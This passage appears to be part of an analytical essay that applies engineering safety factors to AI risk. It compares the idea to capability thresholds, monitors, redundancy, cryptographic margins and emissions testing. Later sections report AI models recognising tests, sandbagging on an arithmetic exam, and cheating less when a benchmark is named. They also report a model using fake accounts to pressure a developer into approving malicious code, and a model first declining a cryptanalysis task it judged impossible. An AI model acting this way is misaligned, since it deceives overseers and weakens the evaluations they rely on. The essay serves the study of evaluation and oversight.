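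Longer tasks would extend the range, but they take a long time to build and time. METR's 2024 protocol describes the typical task at its highest level as 128 hours of work, which is more than three working weeks for one person. The tests also have to be ready before the models are. A set of tasks that takes eight months to build and time would be two doublings behind the models by the end.

Anthropic (2026) described this problem for biological risks when it explained its February rewrite. Its models now pass most of the tests that it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. Passing isn't strong evidence that the risk is high, either, because knowing the answers is different from being able to make a weapon in a laboratory. The company called this a "zone of ambiguity". Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were still ambiguous,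 and stronger models are available before such studies end.

This is partly because developers set the tests below the danger level. Such a test gives a useful early warning the first time a model triggers it, but once every new model triggers it, the developer can no longer use it to tell how far a model is from the danger level. The developer then needs a second test closer to that level, which is likely to be slower, more expensive and more dangerous to run; for biological weapons, for example, the most informative test would be to have someone make one.

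Anthropic ran into the same difficulty with automated research. In February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't fully replace an entry-level researcher, but added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. Its Risk Report that month argued, partly from a survey of how people used the model, that there was very little risk of the model causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field.

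METR reviewed this argument, with access to some unpublished material, and found the evidence inadequate. It criticised the survey's small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted a missing response as a "no". METR's more basic objection was that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. With only the report to go on, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion.

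METR accepted the conclusion anyway, because better evidence had appeared since the model's release. METR's own tests supported it, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated an important field of research. METR expected Anthropic to correct the public report and prepared a second version of its review to match the correction.

The outcome is reassuring about Opus 4.6 but less so about the method. A model's harmless record in use is good evidence, as years of traffic are for a bridge, but it arrives only after people have started using the model, and headroom is supposed to support the decision to let them use it. If the first argument could be wrong without anyone in the company correcting it before publication, the same could happen with a model closer to the threshold.

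### When danger can't be ruled out

Anthropic's 2025 policy required the company to treat a model as dangerous if it couldn't show that the model was far enough below a threshold. The policy rightly required evidence of safety, just as engineers don't put a pressure vessel that can't be inspected into service merely because nobody has found a crack. Anthropic applied this principle in May 2025, when it activated stricter safeguards for some of its models, and it calls its approach to such uncertain cases precautionary.

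After that, headroom below the old threshold no longer supports the claim that the model is safe, but the company can still use headroom below the next one. When a model needed the stricter safeguards, the 2025 policy required a follow-up assessment to show that it didn't need the next level of safeguards. For weapons, the next threshold was the ability to substantially boost the programmes of moderately resourced states. A model might have no headroom left below the threshold for helping amateurs but still be well below the one for helping states. This approach works only if there is a higher threshold with known safeguards, and Anthropic had left the safeguards for its higher levels largely undefined.

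The other option is to raise the capacity. If filters stop almost everyone from getting help with a weapon, society can tolerate a model that knows how to build one. The evidence then has to be much more about the filters, the company's monitoring and its security against theft than about what the model can do. In its current policy, Anthropic expects this change in safety arguments about sabotage by AI systems. An early argument can rely mostly on what the models can't do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the argument will probably also need monitoring, restrictions on the models' access, and evidence that they aren't inclined to deceive or sabotage.

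A company can also limit the demand by restricting access to the model, as an authority can close a weak bridge to lorries. The Code requires signatories to withhold, restrict or withdraw a model whose risks they don't find acceptable. Eadicicco (2026) reported in November, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, that Anthropic had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. Withholding a model from release protects against misuse by customers, but does much less about the risks of a model that the company's own staff rely on. In its policy, Anthropic considers sabotage most likely to become possible first inside AI companies.

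Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains an argument of this newer type. Its case about AI systems that might act against their developers consists of eight claims. The first is a capability claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act in secret. Most of the others concern how likely the models are to have harmful tendencies and how likely the company's safeguards are to prevent a catastrophe if they do. The report lists several limitations, including that the models may be better at acting in secret than the company believes, that capabilities may change suddenly with scale, and that models may recognise tests more often than expected. It states its conclusions in phrases such as "somewhat unlikely" and "likely to be mitigated". These are judgements of probability, so a safety factor can't be calculated from them, and they depend mostly on safeguards outside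 the model.

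## Reserves placed around the learned component

Anthropic's latest safety argument depends mostly on safeguards outside the model. Engineers of cars and aircraft often take the same approach to learned components. They accept that the network will sometimes be wrong and put the reserve in the surrounding system, where they can measure it in metres or seconds. *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (2024) explains that engineers have to rely on other, redundant channels for safety because they lack strong evidence that a learned component will always work as intended.

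### Safe following distance

A car that follows another needs enough room to stop if the car in front brakes hard. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, worked out how much. For two cars driving in the same direction, the minimum safe distance is

*d* = *v*ᵣρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v*ᵣ + *a*ρ)² / (2*b*ᵣ) − *v*f² / (2*b*f)

or zero if this comes out negative. The terms are:

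- *v*ᵣ and *v*f, the speeds of the rear car and the front car
- ρ, the time the rear car takes to respond
- *a*, the most the rear car might accelerate during that time
- *b*ᵣ, the braking the rear car will at least achieve
- *b*f, the hardest braking the front car might do

The first two terms add up to the distance the rear car covers before it starts to brake. The third is its braking distance. The last is the front car's braking distance, which reduces the gap the rear car needs.

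Suppose both cars are doing 30 metres per second (108 kilometres an hour). The rear car responds in half a second, might accelerate at 2 m/s² until then, and brakes at 5 m/s² or more. The front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s². The safe distance is then

15 + 0.25 + 96.1 − 56.25 ≈ 55 metres

A car that needs a gap of 55 metres and stays 83 metres behind the car in front has a safety factor of 83/55, or about 1.5. Demand and capacity are both distances, and a larger gap is safer, at least with respect to the car in front.

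Provided the assumptions hold, the rear car can't hit the car in front if it starts braking as the formula requires whenever the gap becomes too small. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed this with a computer-checked proof. But the assumptions matter a great deal, as the table shows for the car 83 metres behind.

| Assumption changed | Distance needed | Safety factor at 83 metres |
|---|---|---|
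| None | 55 m | 1.5 |
| Front car brakes at 10 m/s² | 66 m | 1.25 |
| Rear car manages only 4 m/s² | 79 m | 1.05 |
| Both of these | 90 m | 0.92 |
| Front car stops dead | 111 m | 0.75 |

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that assuming the worst about the car in front would make normal traffic impossible, and they want regulators to choose the values to assume. Some of the caution would then be in the inputs, as it is when structural engineers assume pessimistic strengths and loads.

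### Errors in the perceived distance

The formula uses the true gap, but the car has only an estimate, which may come from a network. Suppose the estimate is never off by more than 10 percent of the true distance. The car is then safe if it keeps an estimated gap of at least 1.1 × 55, or about 61 metres. This 1.1 is a proper safety factor because it covers an error of known size on a known scale.

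An error in speed matters more than an error in distance. If the front car is doing 27 metres per second when the network estimates 30, the safe distance rises from 55 metres to 66. To cover both this error and the 10 percent error in distance, the estimated gap must be 72 metres, which is 1.3 times the original 55.

All of this requires a limit on the network's error. If the network estimates that a car 55 metres away is 165 metres away, the factor has to be 3. If it misses the car altogether, no factor is large enough, and enlarged boxes have the same problem.

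Even so, moving the reserve outside the network makes the problem smaller. Mistaking a lorry for a bus no longer matters if the estimated distance is right, and developers can check distance estimates on ordinary drives against a more accurate sensor. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) recommends this approach, treating perception as a form of measurement and using its uncertainty to define safety requirements.

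A small error in metres can change what a car should do. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a stopped vehicle 150 metres ahead of a car doing 30 metres per second. The car must start braking at 3 m/s² at once if the vehicle is in its lane, but can carry on if the vehicle is at the side of the road. The two positions may be only 5 metres apart, about 3 percent of the distance to the vehicle. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore measure sideways position in lane widths, so that such an error counts as large.

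A car could also widen its gap when the network is less certain. *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* describes this for platoons, groups of vehicles that drive close together, but warns that the estimated uncertainty is often so high that the system would react too often.

### A simple controller in reserve

*Run-time assurance* limits what a learned component can do while it is operating. A monitor watches the system, and a simple backup controller takes over when the system nears the edge of a safe region. Engineers have to verify only the monitor and the backup. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) states that this verification doesn't get harder as the main controller becomes more complex, and that engineers needn't repeat it when a network is retrained.

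The safe region must exclude situations in which nothing bad has happened yet but harm is already unavoidable. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car 2 feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. It hasn't hit anything, but no controller can prevent the crash. The backup must therefore take over while its own manoeuvre can still succeed.

In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 fighter passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. A system that predicts collisions with the ground then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. It would have done the same if a neural network had been flying, because it responds to the aircraft's path regardless of the cause.

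Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a gentler version on a modified F-16 in September 2024. Instead of switching abruptly, their system mixes the pilot's command with that of a backup manoeuvre, a level turn through 180 degrees. The backup's share is

λ = e^(−*qh*)

Here *h* is the smallest margin the aircraft would have left if it began the backup manoeuvre now, and *q* sets how early the system steps in. If *h* is in seconds and *q* is 0.5, the backup has less than 1 percent of the control at a margin of 10 seconds, 37 percent at 2 seconds, and all of it at zero.

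The pilots deliberately tried to break the limits, which included a floor of 18,700 feet, a ceiling of 22,700 feet and the edge of a permitted airspace. The system passed all 14 tests and kept the aircraft within these boundaries. However, the force on the pilot exceeded its 4 g limit by fractions of a g, because the aircraft's response was more complicated than the simple model in the software. Singletary and colleagues note that an extra margin on the commanded force could prevent this. For instance, if flight records showed overshoots of up to 0.3 g, a command limit of 3.7 g would keep the force within 4 g.

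This margin is much like the ones structural engineers use. It covers an error in a theory, and test flights show how large that error tends to be. But a human flew the aircraft in these tests, so they are evidence about the backup and the aircraft model, not about learned controllers. The monitor also had reliable measurements of altitude and position, which a car detecting pedestrians doesn't have.

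### When the monitor also has to see

A car's monitor has to detect obstacles, and if it used the same kind of network as the main system, it might miss the same ones. The monitor in *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) instead uses lidar, which measures distances with laser light, and a conventional geometric algorithm. The algorithm is guaranteed to detect any obstacle at distance *x* whose height is at least *kx* + *b*, where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the settings.

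The guarantee implies a speed limit. If *k* is 0.01 and *b* is 0.2 metres, the algorithm is certain to detect a car 1.5 metres high from 130 metres away, but a person lying in the road, 0.3 metres high, from only 10 metres. With a response time of half a second and braking at 5 m/s², the vehicle can stop in time for the car from about 121 kilometres an hour, but for the person from only about 28. The algorithm doesn't need to identify an obstacle, so a carnival costume wouldn't make it fail. The designer still has to decide how small an obstacle the vehicle must stop for.

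Bansal and colleagues tested the idea in a driving simulator. They made the driving network behave as if it had missed a stationary obstacle, either in the car's own lane or in the next one, and ran each combination of conditions ten times.

| System | Collisions, obstacle in own lane | Routes completed, obstacle in next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Network with lidar monitor | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
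| Same, but the monitor also uses the network's lane markings | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The lidar monitor prevented every collision, but it also usually stopped the car for an obstacle the car could have passed. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) describes existing runtime assurance designs as overly conservative and, in principle, still able to violate safety.

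Letting the monitor use the network's lane markings made it much less conservative but reintroduced some dependence on the network. The researchers estimate the effect with three probabilities. Let *f*₁ be the chance that wrong lane markings cause a failure directly, *f*₂ the chance that a missed obstacle does, and *f*₃ the chance that wrong lane markings mislead the monitor. If the network gets both the lane and the obstacle wrong, the chance of failure is

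*f*₁ + *f*₂*f*₃ − *f*₁*f*₂*f*₃

With invented values of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, this comes to 56 percent. It would be 92 percent without a monitor and 20 percent with a monitor that does not use the lane markings.

Bansal and colleagues argue that errors in lane detection are dangerous whatever the monitor does, so the monitor may as well assume that the lane markings are right. That is reasonable if lane detection and obstacle detection rarely fail together. Bansal and colleagues call the two independent because neither feeds into the other, but low sun in the camera could still spoil both. They also prove that the original guarantee fails if the monitor uses anything the obstacle detector depends on, such as a shared image-preparation step.

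The guarantee also holds only if the sensors work and obstacles stand still or move away, so it doesn't cover a child running into the road.

### Redundancy and shared causes

Many engineers would simply add a second detector. If two detectors each miss 1 obstacle in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both miss the same obstacle once in a million. If a tenth of each detector's failures have a cause that affects both, this happens about once in 10,000:

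0.1 × 0.001 + (0.9 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.0001

The second detector has reduced failures by a factor of 10, whereas the calculation that assumed independence gave 1,000. A third detector with the same weakness would hardly help, because the shared cause would disable it too.

Even without a shared defect, two detectors can miss the same obstacle more often than their separate miss rates suggest. Suppose 1 percent of obstacles are hard to see, and each detector misses a tenth of those and none of the others. Each detector misses 1 in 1,000 obstacles overall. If their failures on the hard obstacles are independent, both miss 1 in 100 of those, which is again 1 in 10,000 overall.

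In a 1986 study of ordinary software, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities independently write 27 versions of the same program, then ran each version on a million test cases. Different versions failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

Language models also make correlated errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. The errors of larger and more accurate models were highly correlated, even when the models came from different companies. A developer who uses one model to check another therefore gets less protection than if the models' errors were independent.

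Independence also greatly affects how much testing a car needs. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aim for at most one fatal accident caused by the car per billion hours of driving, a thousandth of the rate they give for human drivers. Showing this directly would take about a billion hours, or some 30 billion miles, and the developer would have to start again after every change to the software. A car that exactly met the target would have a 37 percent chance of driving a billion hours without such an accident, so even a perfect record would be weak evidence.

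One solution is to use three separate sensing systems and follow the majority. Suppose each system misses a danger with probability at most *p*, and any two miss the same danger with probability at most *cp*², where *c* is 1 if they are independent. The majority then misses a danger with probability at most 3*cp*². The same bound applies to reporting a danger that isn't there, so the probability of either error is at most 6*cp*². If *p* is 1 in 100,000 per hour and *c* is 1, this bound is 0.6 in a billion per hour. The developer can test each system separately, for on the order of 100,000 hours instead of a billion.

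This depends almost entirely on *c*. If a tenth of each system's misses share a cause with another system's, two systems miss the same danger about once in a million hours. *c* is then 10,000, and the car falls short of its target by a factor of at least 1,000. Tests of 100,000 hours would probably contain no joint failures, so they would not reveal the problem. Confirming that *c* is close to 1 would take billions of hours of joint testing, which the method was supposed to avoid.

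The developer therefore needs another reason to believe in independence, and the physics of different sensors provides a fairly good one. Radar works in bad weather, which may impair a camera, but it may be confused by metal objects, which a camera handles well. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expect it to make the camera miss objects and the lidar report objects that aren't there. This argument is much weaker for two networks that use the same camera or were trained on images with the same gaps.

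### Barriers of different kinds

Redundancy works best when the parts have little in common, and *multiple safety barriers* rely on the same idea. In the Swedish plan for nuclear waste that Hansson describes, a copper canister holds the waste, clay surrounds the canister, and both lie deep in rock chosen to slow any leak. By the usual calculations, fewer barriers would be enough, but the extra ones are there in case the canister fails for a reason nobody included in the calculations.

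His counterexample is the Titanic. The ship had 16 watertight compartments and could stay afloat with 4 of them flooded. People therefore considered it unsinkable, and it carried lifeboats for only about half of those on board. Hansson also imagines a new ship with such a low calculated risk of sinking that lifeboats would cost over a billion dollars per life saved. He thinks a good engineer should install them anyway, because the calculation may be wrong.

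The ship's compartments had a safety margin in the ordinary sense, since a designer could count how many might flood. The lifeboats added nothing to that margin, but they would have worked however the hull failed. A car with a learned detector can have similar barriers, such as a lidar monitor, a front end that gives way when it hits someone, and a low speed limit near schools, which helps even if every detector misses a child.

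There is no way to calculate how many barriers are enough, and Hansson's argument could justify adding them without limit. The argument is most convincing as a reason not to remove a barrier merely because an earlier one appears reliable on paper. A developer might be tempted to do this when a new version of the network scores better in tests.

### What standards ask for

Under safety standards, the reserve has tended to be placed outside the learned component. Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, found that the standards of the time contained no concrete requirements for such components. The usual solution was to add a separate safety monitor. If the monitor was sufficiently independent of the learned component, the monitor had to meet the strict requirements and the learned component could be classed as not safety-related.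 As an alternative, Morikawa and Matsubara proposed using at least three learned components with different inputs, or with different models, training data and development teams.

The International Organization for Standardization has since published ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), a specification for AI in road vehicles. It covers training data, protective measures in the surrounding system, testing, and the evidence for an overall safety argument.

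*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a US National Academies report, also recommends changes around the network. Developers should divide the conditions of use into scenarios and set requirements for each, so that good results on common cases can't hide bad ones on rare cases. Each learned component should report calibrated uncertainty and have a detector for unfamiliar inputs. Another detector should flag when the system leaves the conditions it was designed for. A separate team should collect its own data for testing.

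The report doesn't turn these requirements into a safety factor. A car should leave a "very large margin of safety" around an unfamiliar object that might move, but the report gives no figure for that margin. Designers choose the accuracy of each component by weighing the cost of more data against the cost of handling errors elsewhere in the system.

Aviation has a numerical limit expressed as a probability. Hobbs and colleagues explain that a failure counts as "extremely improbable" only if it happens no more than about once in a billion flight hours. That limit applies to the failure's effect on the aircraft, so a network with a much higher error rate could in principle be used in an aircraft that meets it, if the rest of the design catches enough of the errors.

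The protective detectors can also fail. The National Academies note that a detector for unfamiliar objects can miss an object that differs from the training data in a feature that never varied within that data. Developers can estimate the detector's error rate only with unfamiliar objects they have thought of, and they can't check before deployment whether those resemble the ones the system will encounter. Proofs can't yet replace these estimates, because the National Academies judge current verification methods to be orders of magnitude short of handling the networks cars use for vision.

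## Attackers and models that recognise tests

Designers size the reserves around a learned component mostly for trouble that arrives by chance. Fog and low sun, for example, occur regardless of when a detector is weakest. An attacker will wait for that moment, which breaks the independence condition because the demand then depends on the capacity.

A bigger safety factor makes a rod safer only because very heavy loads are rarer than moderately heavy ones. It moves the point of failure further into the tail of the load's distribution, to loads that the weather rarely produces. An attacker searches for a load that causes failure, rather than drawing one from that distribution, and then applies it as often as they like. The load's rarity hardly matters as long as the attacker can produce it.

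Suppose a classifier gets one picture in a billion wrong, which corresponds to a β of about 6. A car's camera that takes 30 pictures a second would need more than a year of non-stop driving to collect a billion. But an attacker who tries 1,000 random pictures a second on a copy of the network would find a failure in about 12 days on average, and could then use it against every car that runs the same network. If failures were a thousand times rarer, the search would take 32 years, but an attacker with a thousand computers would still need only 12 days. Random guessing is also a very slow way to search. In the earlier grey picture, a deliberately chosen change moved the network's lead 100 times as far as random noise of the same size.

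A certified radius survives this argument, since the proof covers the worst change within its distance, but an attacker is free to go further.

### Effort as the scale

The best reply is that attackers have limited time, money and computing power, so a defence holds if breaking it requires more than they have. The demand is then the effort an attacker can spend, and the capacity is the effort a successful attack takes.

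Safes are already rated by how long they resist attack. A safe with the American rating TL-15 has withstood specialists with hand and power tools for 15 minutes of working time. If guards can reach the safe within 10 minutes, it has a safety factor of 1.5, however many burglars there are.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured the safeguards of AI models in the same unit. Its testers look for a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules. According to the government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, a roughly 40-fold improvement, though they still found a way past every system they tested. For an attacker willing to spend a 40-hour week, an increase from 10 minutes to just under 7 hours would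 raise the safety factor from 0.004 to 0.17.

An attacker's effort is harder to count for a model than for a safe, because thousands of people can copy a universal jailbreak that one person found, while a burglar has to drill each safe separately. Defences that looked strong in fixed tests have also often failed against attackers who adapt.

### Security margins in cryptography

Cryptographers have the most developed version of this scale. A *cipher* scrambles messages with a secret key, and a key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. An attacker trying a billion billion keys a second would need about 11 trillion years to try every 128-bit key.

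Assume that the strongest attacker can manage 2⁸⁰ steps. The safety factor of a 128-bit key is then

2¹²⁸ / 2⁸⁰ = 2⁴⁸

or about 280 trillion. Cryptographers usually just subtract the exponents and call this a margin of 48 bits. No bridge has a factor anywhere near that, and it costs very little, because a somewhat longer key hardly slows a computer down.

But the factor covers only attackers who guess. A flaw in the cipher's design might let someone find the key with far less work, so designers keep a second reserve. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the most widely used cipher of its kind, scrambles a message by repeating the same operation. Each repetition is a *round*, and the version with a 128-bit key has 10. Researchers attack weakened versions with fewer rounds and have broken up to 7, which leaves a reserve of 3 rounds, or a factor of 10/7 ≈ 1.4. Even the attack on 7 rounds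 is theoretical, since it assumes that the attacker can have 2¹⁰⁵ messages of their own choice encrypted.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude Mythos Preview improved on several such attacks. The model made the attack on 7 rounds of AES 200 to 800 times faster, though it is still far too slow to carry out. The best earlier attack on 13 rounds of LEA, a 24-round cipher for low-power devices, needed 2⁹⁸ pairs of messages. The new one needs fewer than 2³⁰ messages, about a billion, and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer.

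Neither margin changed when counted in rounds. LEA's ratio is still 24/13, or about 1.8, even though a previously impractical attack now takes an hour. The full cipher remains unbroken, but a designer who looked only at the number of rounds would miss most of the improvement in attacks.

### HAWK

The same work produced a clearer case of a margin lost to a new idea. HAWK is a digital signature scheme designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. Digital signatures prove who sent a message. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard and had passed two rounds of expert review over two years.

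HAWK's security depends on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Mathematicians had proved that an attack would be possible if someone could efficiently find a certain hidden symmetry, but nobody knew whether this could be done for HAWK's lattice. Mythos, working with an Anthropic researcher who wasn't an expert on lattices, found such a symmetry in about 60 hours for about $100,000.

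The expected number of steps needed to recover the key for HAWK-256, the smallest version, fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸. At a billion steps a second, recovering the key would take less than five minutes instead of 585 years.

Anthropic describes this as cutting the effective key size in half. A safety factor of 2 would cover a halving of strength in steel, but it is far too small here because key size is an exponent. If a new idea reduces a 128-bit scheme to 64 bits, the attacker's work falls by a factor of 2⁶⁴, and the 48-bit margin in the earlier example becomes a 16-bit shortfall. To survive a halving against an attacker who can manage 2⁸⁰ steps, the scheme would have needed 160 bits from the start.

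The larger versions of HAWK are still impractical to attack. Doubling the keys would restore the original strength, but it would remove many of the reasons for choosing HAWK, much as a safety factor of 5 would keep an airliner on the ground. PostQuantum.com reported that the designers withdrew the scheme the next day. Researchers completely broke SIKE, a candidate in an earlier US competition, in an hour on a laptop.

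The capacity in all these calculations is the amount of work required by the best attack anyone has found. The true capacity can't be higher than that and may be much lower, so any error makes the design look stronger than it is. Cryptographers address this through public scrutiny. AES has had a quarter of a century of it, which serves as evidence in the way that a record of standing bridges does for steel. This is a good approach, but the record reflects what human researchers could find, and a new method of analysis can make a cipher easier to break, whereas it can't weaken steel. If a model can find in 60 hours what reviewers missed in two years, surviving review is weaker evidence of security than it was. Anthropic also warns that many ciphers in current use have had too little scrutiny and may contain serious flaws that models will soon be able to find.

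### Volkswagen's emissions software

Independence can also fail because the component behaves differently while someone is measuring it. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of selling about 482,000 diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test. The software detected the test from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. (On a test stand the wheels turn but nobody steers.) It ran the full emission controls during a test but cut them back on the road, where the cars gave off up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen said that about 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

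The limit was 0.07 grams per mile. A car that emitted 0.05 grams per mile on the test stand would have had a safety factor of 1.4. The same car emitted 2.8 grams per mile on the road, 40 times the limit, which gives a safety factor of 0.025.

A stricter limit would not have closed that gap. If the agency had halved the limit to 0.035 grams, Volkswagen would have had to improve the car's behaviour on the test stand but could have left its behaviour on the road unchanged.

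### Models that suspect a test

Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to recognise tests, but a language model can learn to tell tests from real use without anyone intending it. Researchers call this ability *evaluation awareness*. They look for it in the reasoning a model writes before it acts, or in the network's internal activity.

It is now very common for models to recognise tests. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), in 96 percent of cases a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

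Anthropic's own, narrower figure comes from audits of the model in which an investigator examined the network's internal activity and a judge scored how far any awareness of a test affected what the model did. The score was high enough to link that awareness to a concrete choice in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32 percent for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes these numbers from the system card, the developer's report on a new model.

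Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low. Help Net Security reported that the company also considers the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict because it so often identifies situations as possible tests. cheema objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changes the model's behaviour. Anyone setting a safety factor would need that estimate, because 96 percent awareness would be harmless if it had no effect on behaviour.

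### Recognising a test and doing worse on it

Models can score higher on a test by recognising it. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out that it was taking BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web, and decrypted the answers. A score obtained like that overstates how well the model can search.

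The evidence on whether awareness of being tested changes behaviour is mixed. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests, unlike Volkswagen's cars, which did better when tested. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but correct and incorrect descriptions of the test's purpose moved the results substantially in opposite directions.

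peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found a pattern closer to Volkswagen's. The experiment used a task that tempts models to cheat, with and without an opening line that identified it as part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave.

| Model | Runs with cheating, without the line | Runs with cheating, with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
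| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

peralice calls the result very tentative, since it took only a couple of days and rests on one change to one task. It doesn't necessarily contradict the OpenAI study. The added line told the model what the benchmark measured as well as that it was a benchmark, and Hsu and Arnesen found that the purpose is what matters.

The same uncertainty affects the most serious incident so far in a British government test. In July 2026 Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer into approving malicious code. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often concluded in its reasoning, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated too. But it also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.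 The researchers therefore recommend counting bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning treats the situation as a simulation.

Newer Claude models attacked less often in these replays but mentioned more often that they were being tested. AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of being tested explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The attack rate alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

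The claim that models deliberately underperform, or *sandbag*, is stronger than any of this. The best-known demonstration is from 2024, when Apollo Research gave models an arithmetic exam along with a document explaining that a high score would cause developers to remove their arithmetic skills. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which could answer nearly every question, got only about a third right. This shows that a model can sandbag when it has a clear reason to. It is much weaker evidence that models sandbag in ordinary tests of dangerous capabilities, and there is little public evidence that they do. Developers take the possibility seriously. The system card for Mythos Preview has a section on potential sandbagging in such tests, and Anthropic made sandbagging a separate item in its August risk report, where the company judged that catastrophic harm from sandbagging was likely to be mitigated.

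A model can also underperform without any motive to hide its ability. When Anthropic first asked Claude to improve on the known attacks on AES, it wouldn't seriously try because it thought the task was impossible. A researcher wrote a few short messages insisting on original research, and within days Claude had found a new attack. Someone who had stopped after the first runs would have recorded that the model couldn't do it.

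### Whether a larger factor helps

A safety factor can cover the difference between tests and real use if that difference is stable and someone has measured it. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 percent of test cases, and earlier models misbehaved up to three times as often in use as in tests. The developer can then plan for 3 percent. Hsu and Arnesen report that OpenAI has started to track this difference for its own models, and setting such a factor would require a record of that kind.

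The gap may not be stable, though. In peralice's experiment, Fable 5.1 cheated 57/53 ≈ 1.1 times as often without the line as with it. For Fable 5.2, the next version, the ratio was 34/7 ≈ 4.9. A developer who doubled the first model's factor for caution would still have underestimated the second's by more than a factor of 2. The gap can also have either sign. All six models in the OpenAI study looked worse in tests than in use, so adding a safety factor would have made an already pessimistic estimate more pessimistic.

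A component that responds to the requirement itself is a much worse problem. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can do tasks that take a person 40 hours, and the developer requires a capability buffer of 4. A model that sandbags to pass will fail every task longer than 10 hours. If the developer raises the buffer to 8, it will fail every task longer than 5 hours. The measured headroom doubles, but the model's capabilities stay the same. A larger factor covers a larger error in the structural case because the error existed before anyone chose the factor, whereas the error from sandbagging grows with the factor.

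A larger safety factor can compensate for a known, consistent bias in how a model behaves on tests, but not for a model that adapts its behaviour to the threshold. There is no public evidence that current models game capability thresholds in this way, but a model that did so successfully would look just like one whose capabilities were well below the threshold.

### Restoring independence

Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests came to light after researchers at West Virginia University put portable instruments in its cars in 2013 and drove them on ordinary roads. A Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted nitrogen oxides and a Passat 5 to 20 times. The European Union has required road tests for new models since 2017. At first it let cars emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, and later 1.43 times, partly because portable instruments are less accurate. Regulators thus accepted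 a larger measurement error in exchange for a test that the car couldn't easily recognise. This seems a good trade, because a safety factor can cover an error of known size.

*Deployment simulation* is OpenAI's counterpart of the road test. The company gives a new model the beginnings of real past conversations and grades what it does next. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a trial with GPT-5.4. When the frequency of a kind of bad behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release, the method had predicted the direction of change 92 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for a baseline built from deliberately difficult prompts. The model's signs of evaluation awareness in the simulation were also much closer to those in real use than its signs in traditional tests were.

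The method has two weaknesses. When a model uses tools, such as files or network services, another model has to simulate their responses, and making these realistic is the hardest part. Replays also reveal little about rare behaviour. If something never occurs in 100,000 conversations, its true rate may still be as high as about 3 in 100,000, or up to 3,000 cases a day in a service with 100 million conversations a day. An attacker would look for those cases, so developers still need tests that search for failures, and those are the tests a model can most easily recognise.

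Companies usually can't share private conversations with outsiders, so OpenAI tried the method with WildChat, a public collection of chats, and found that the predictions were still informative.

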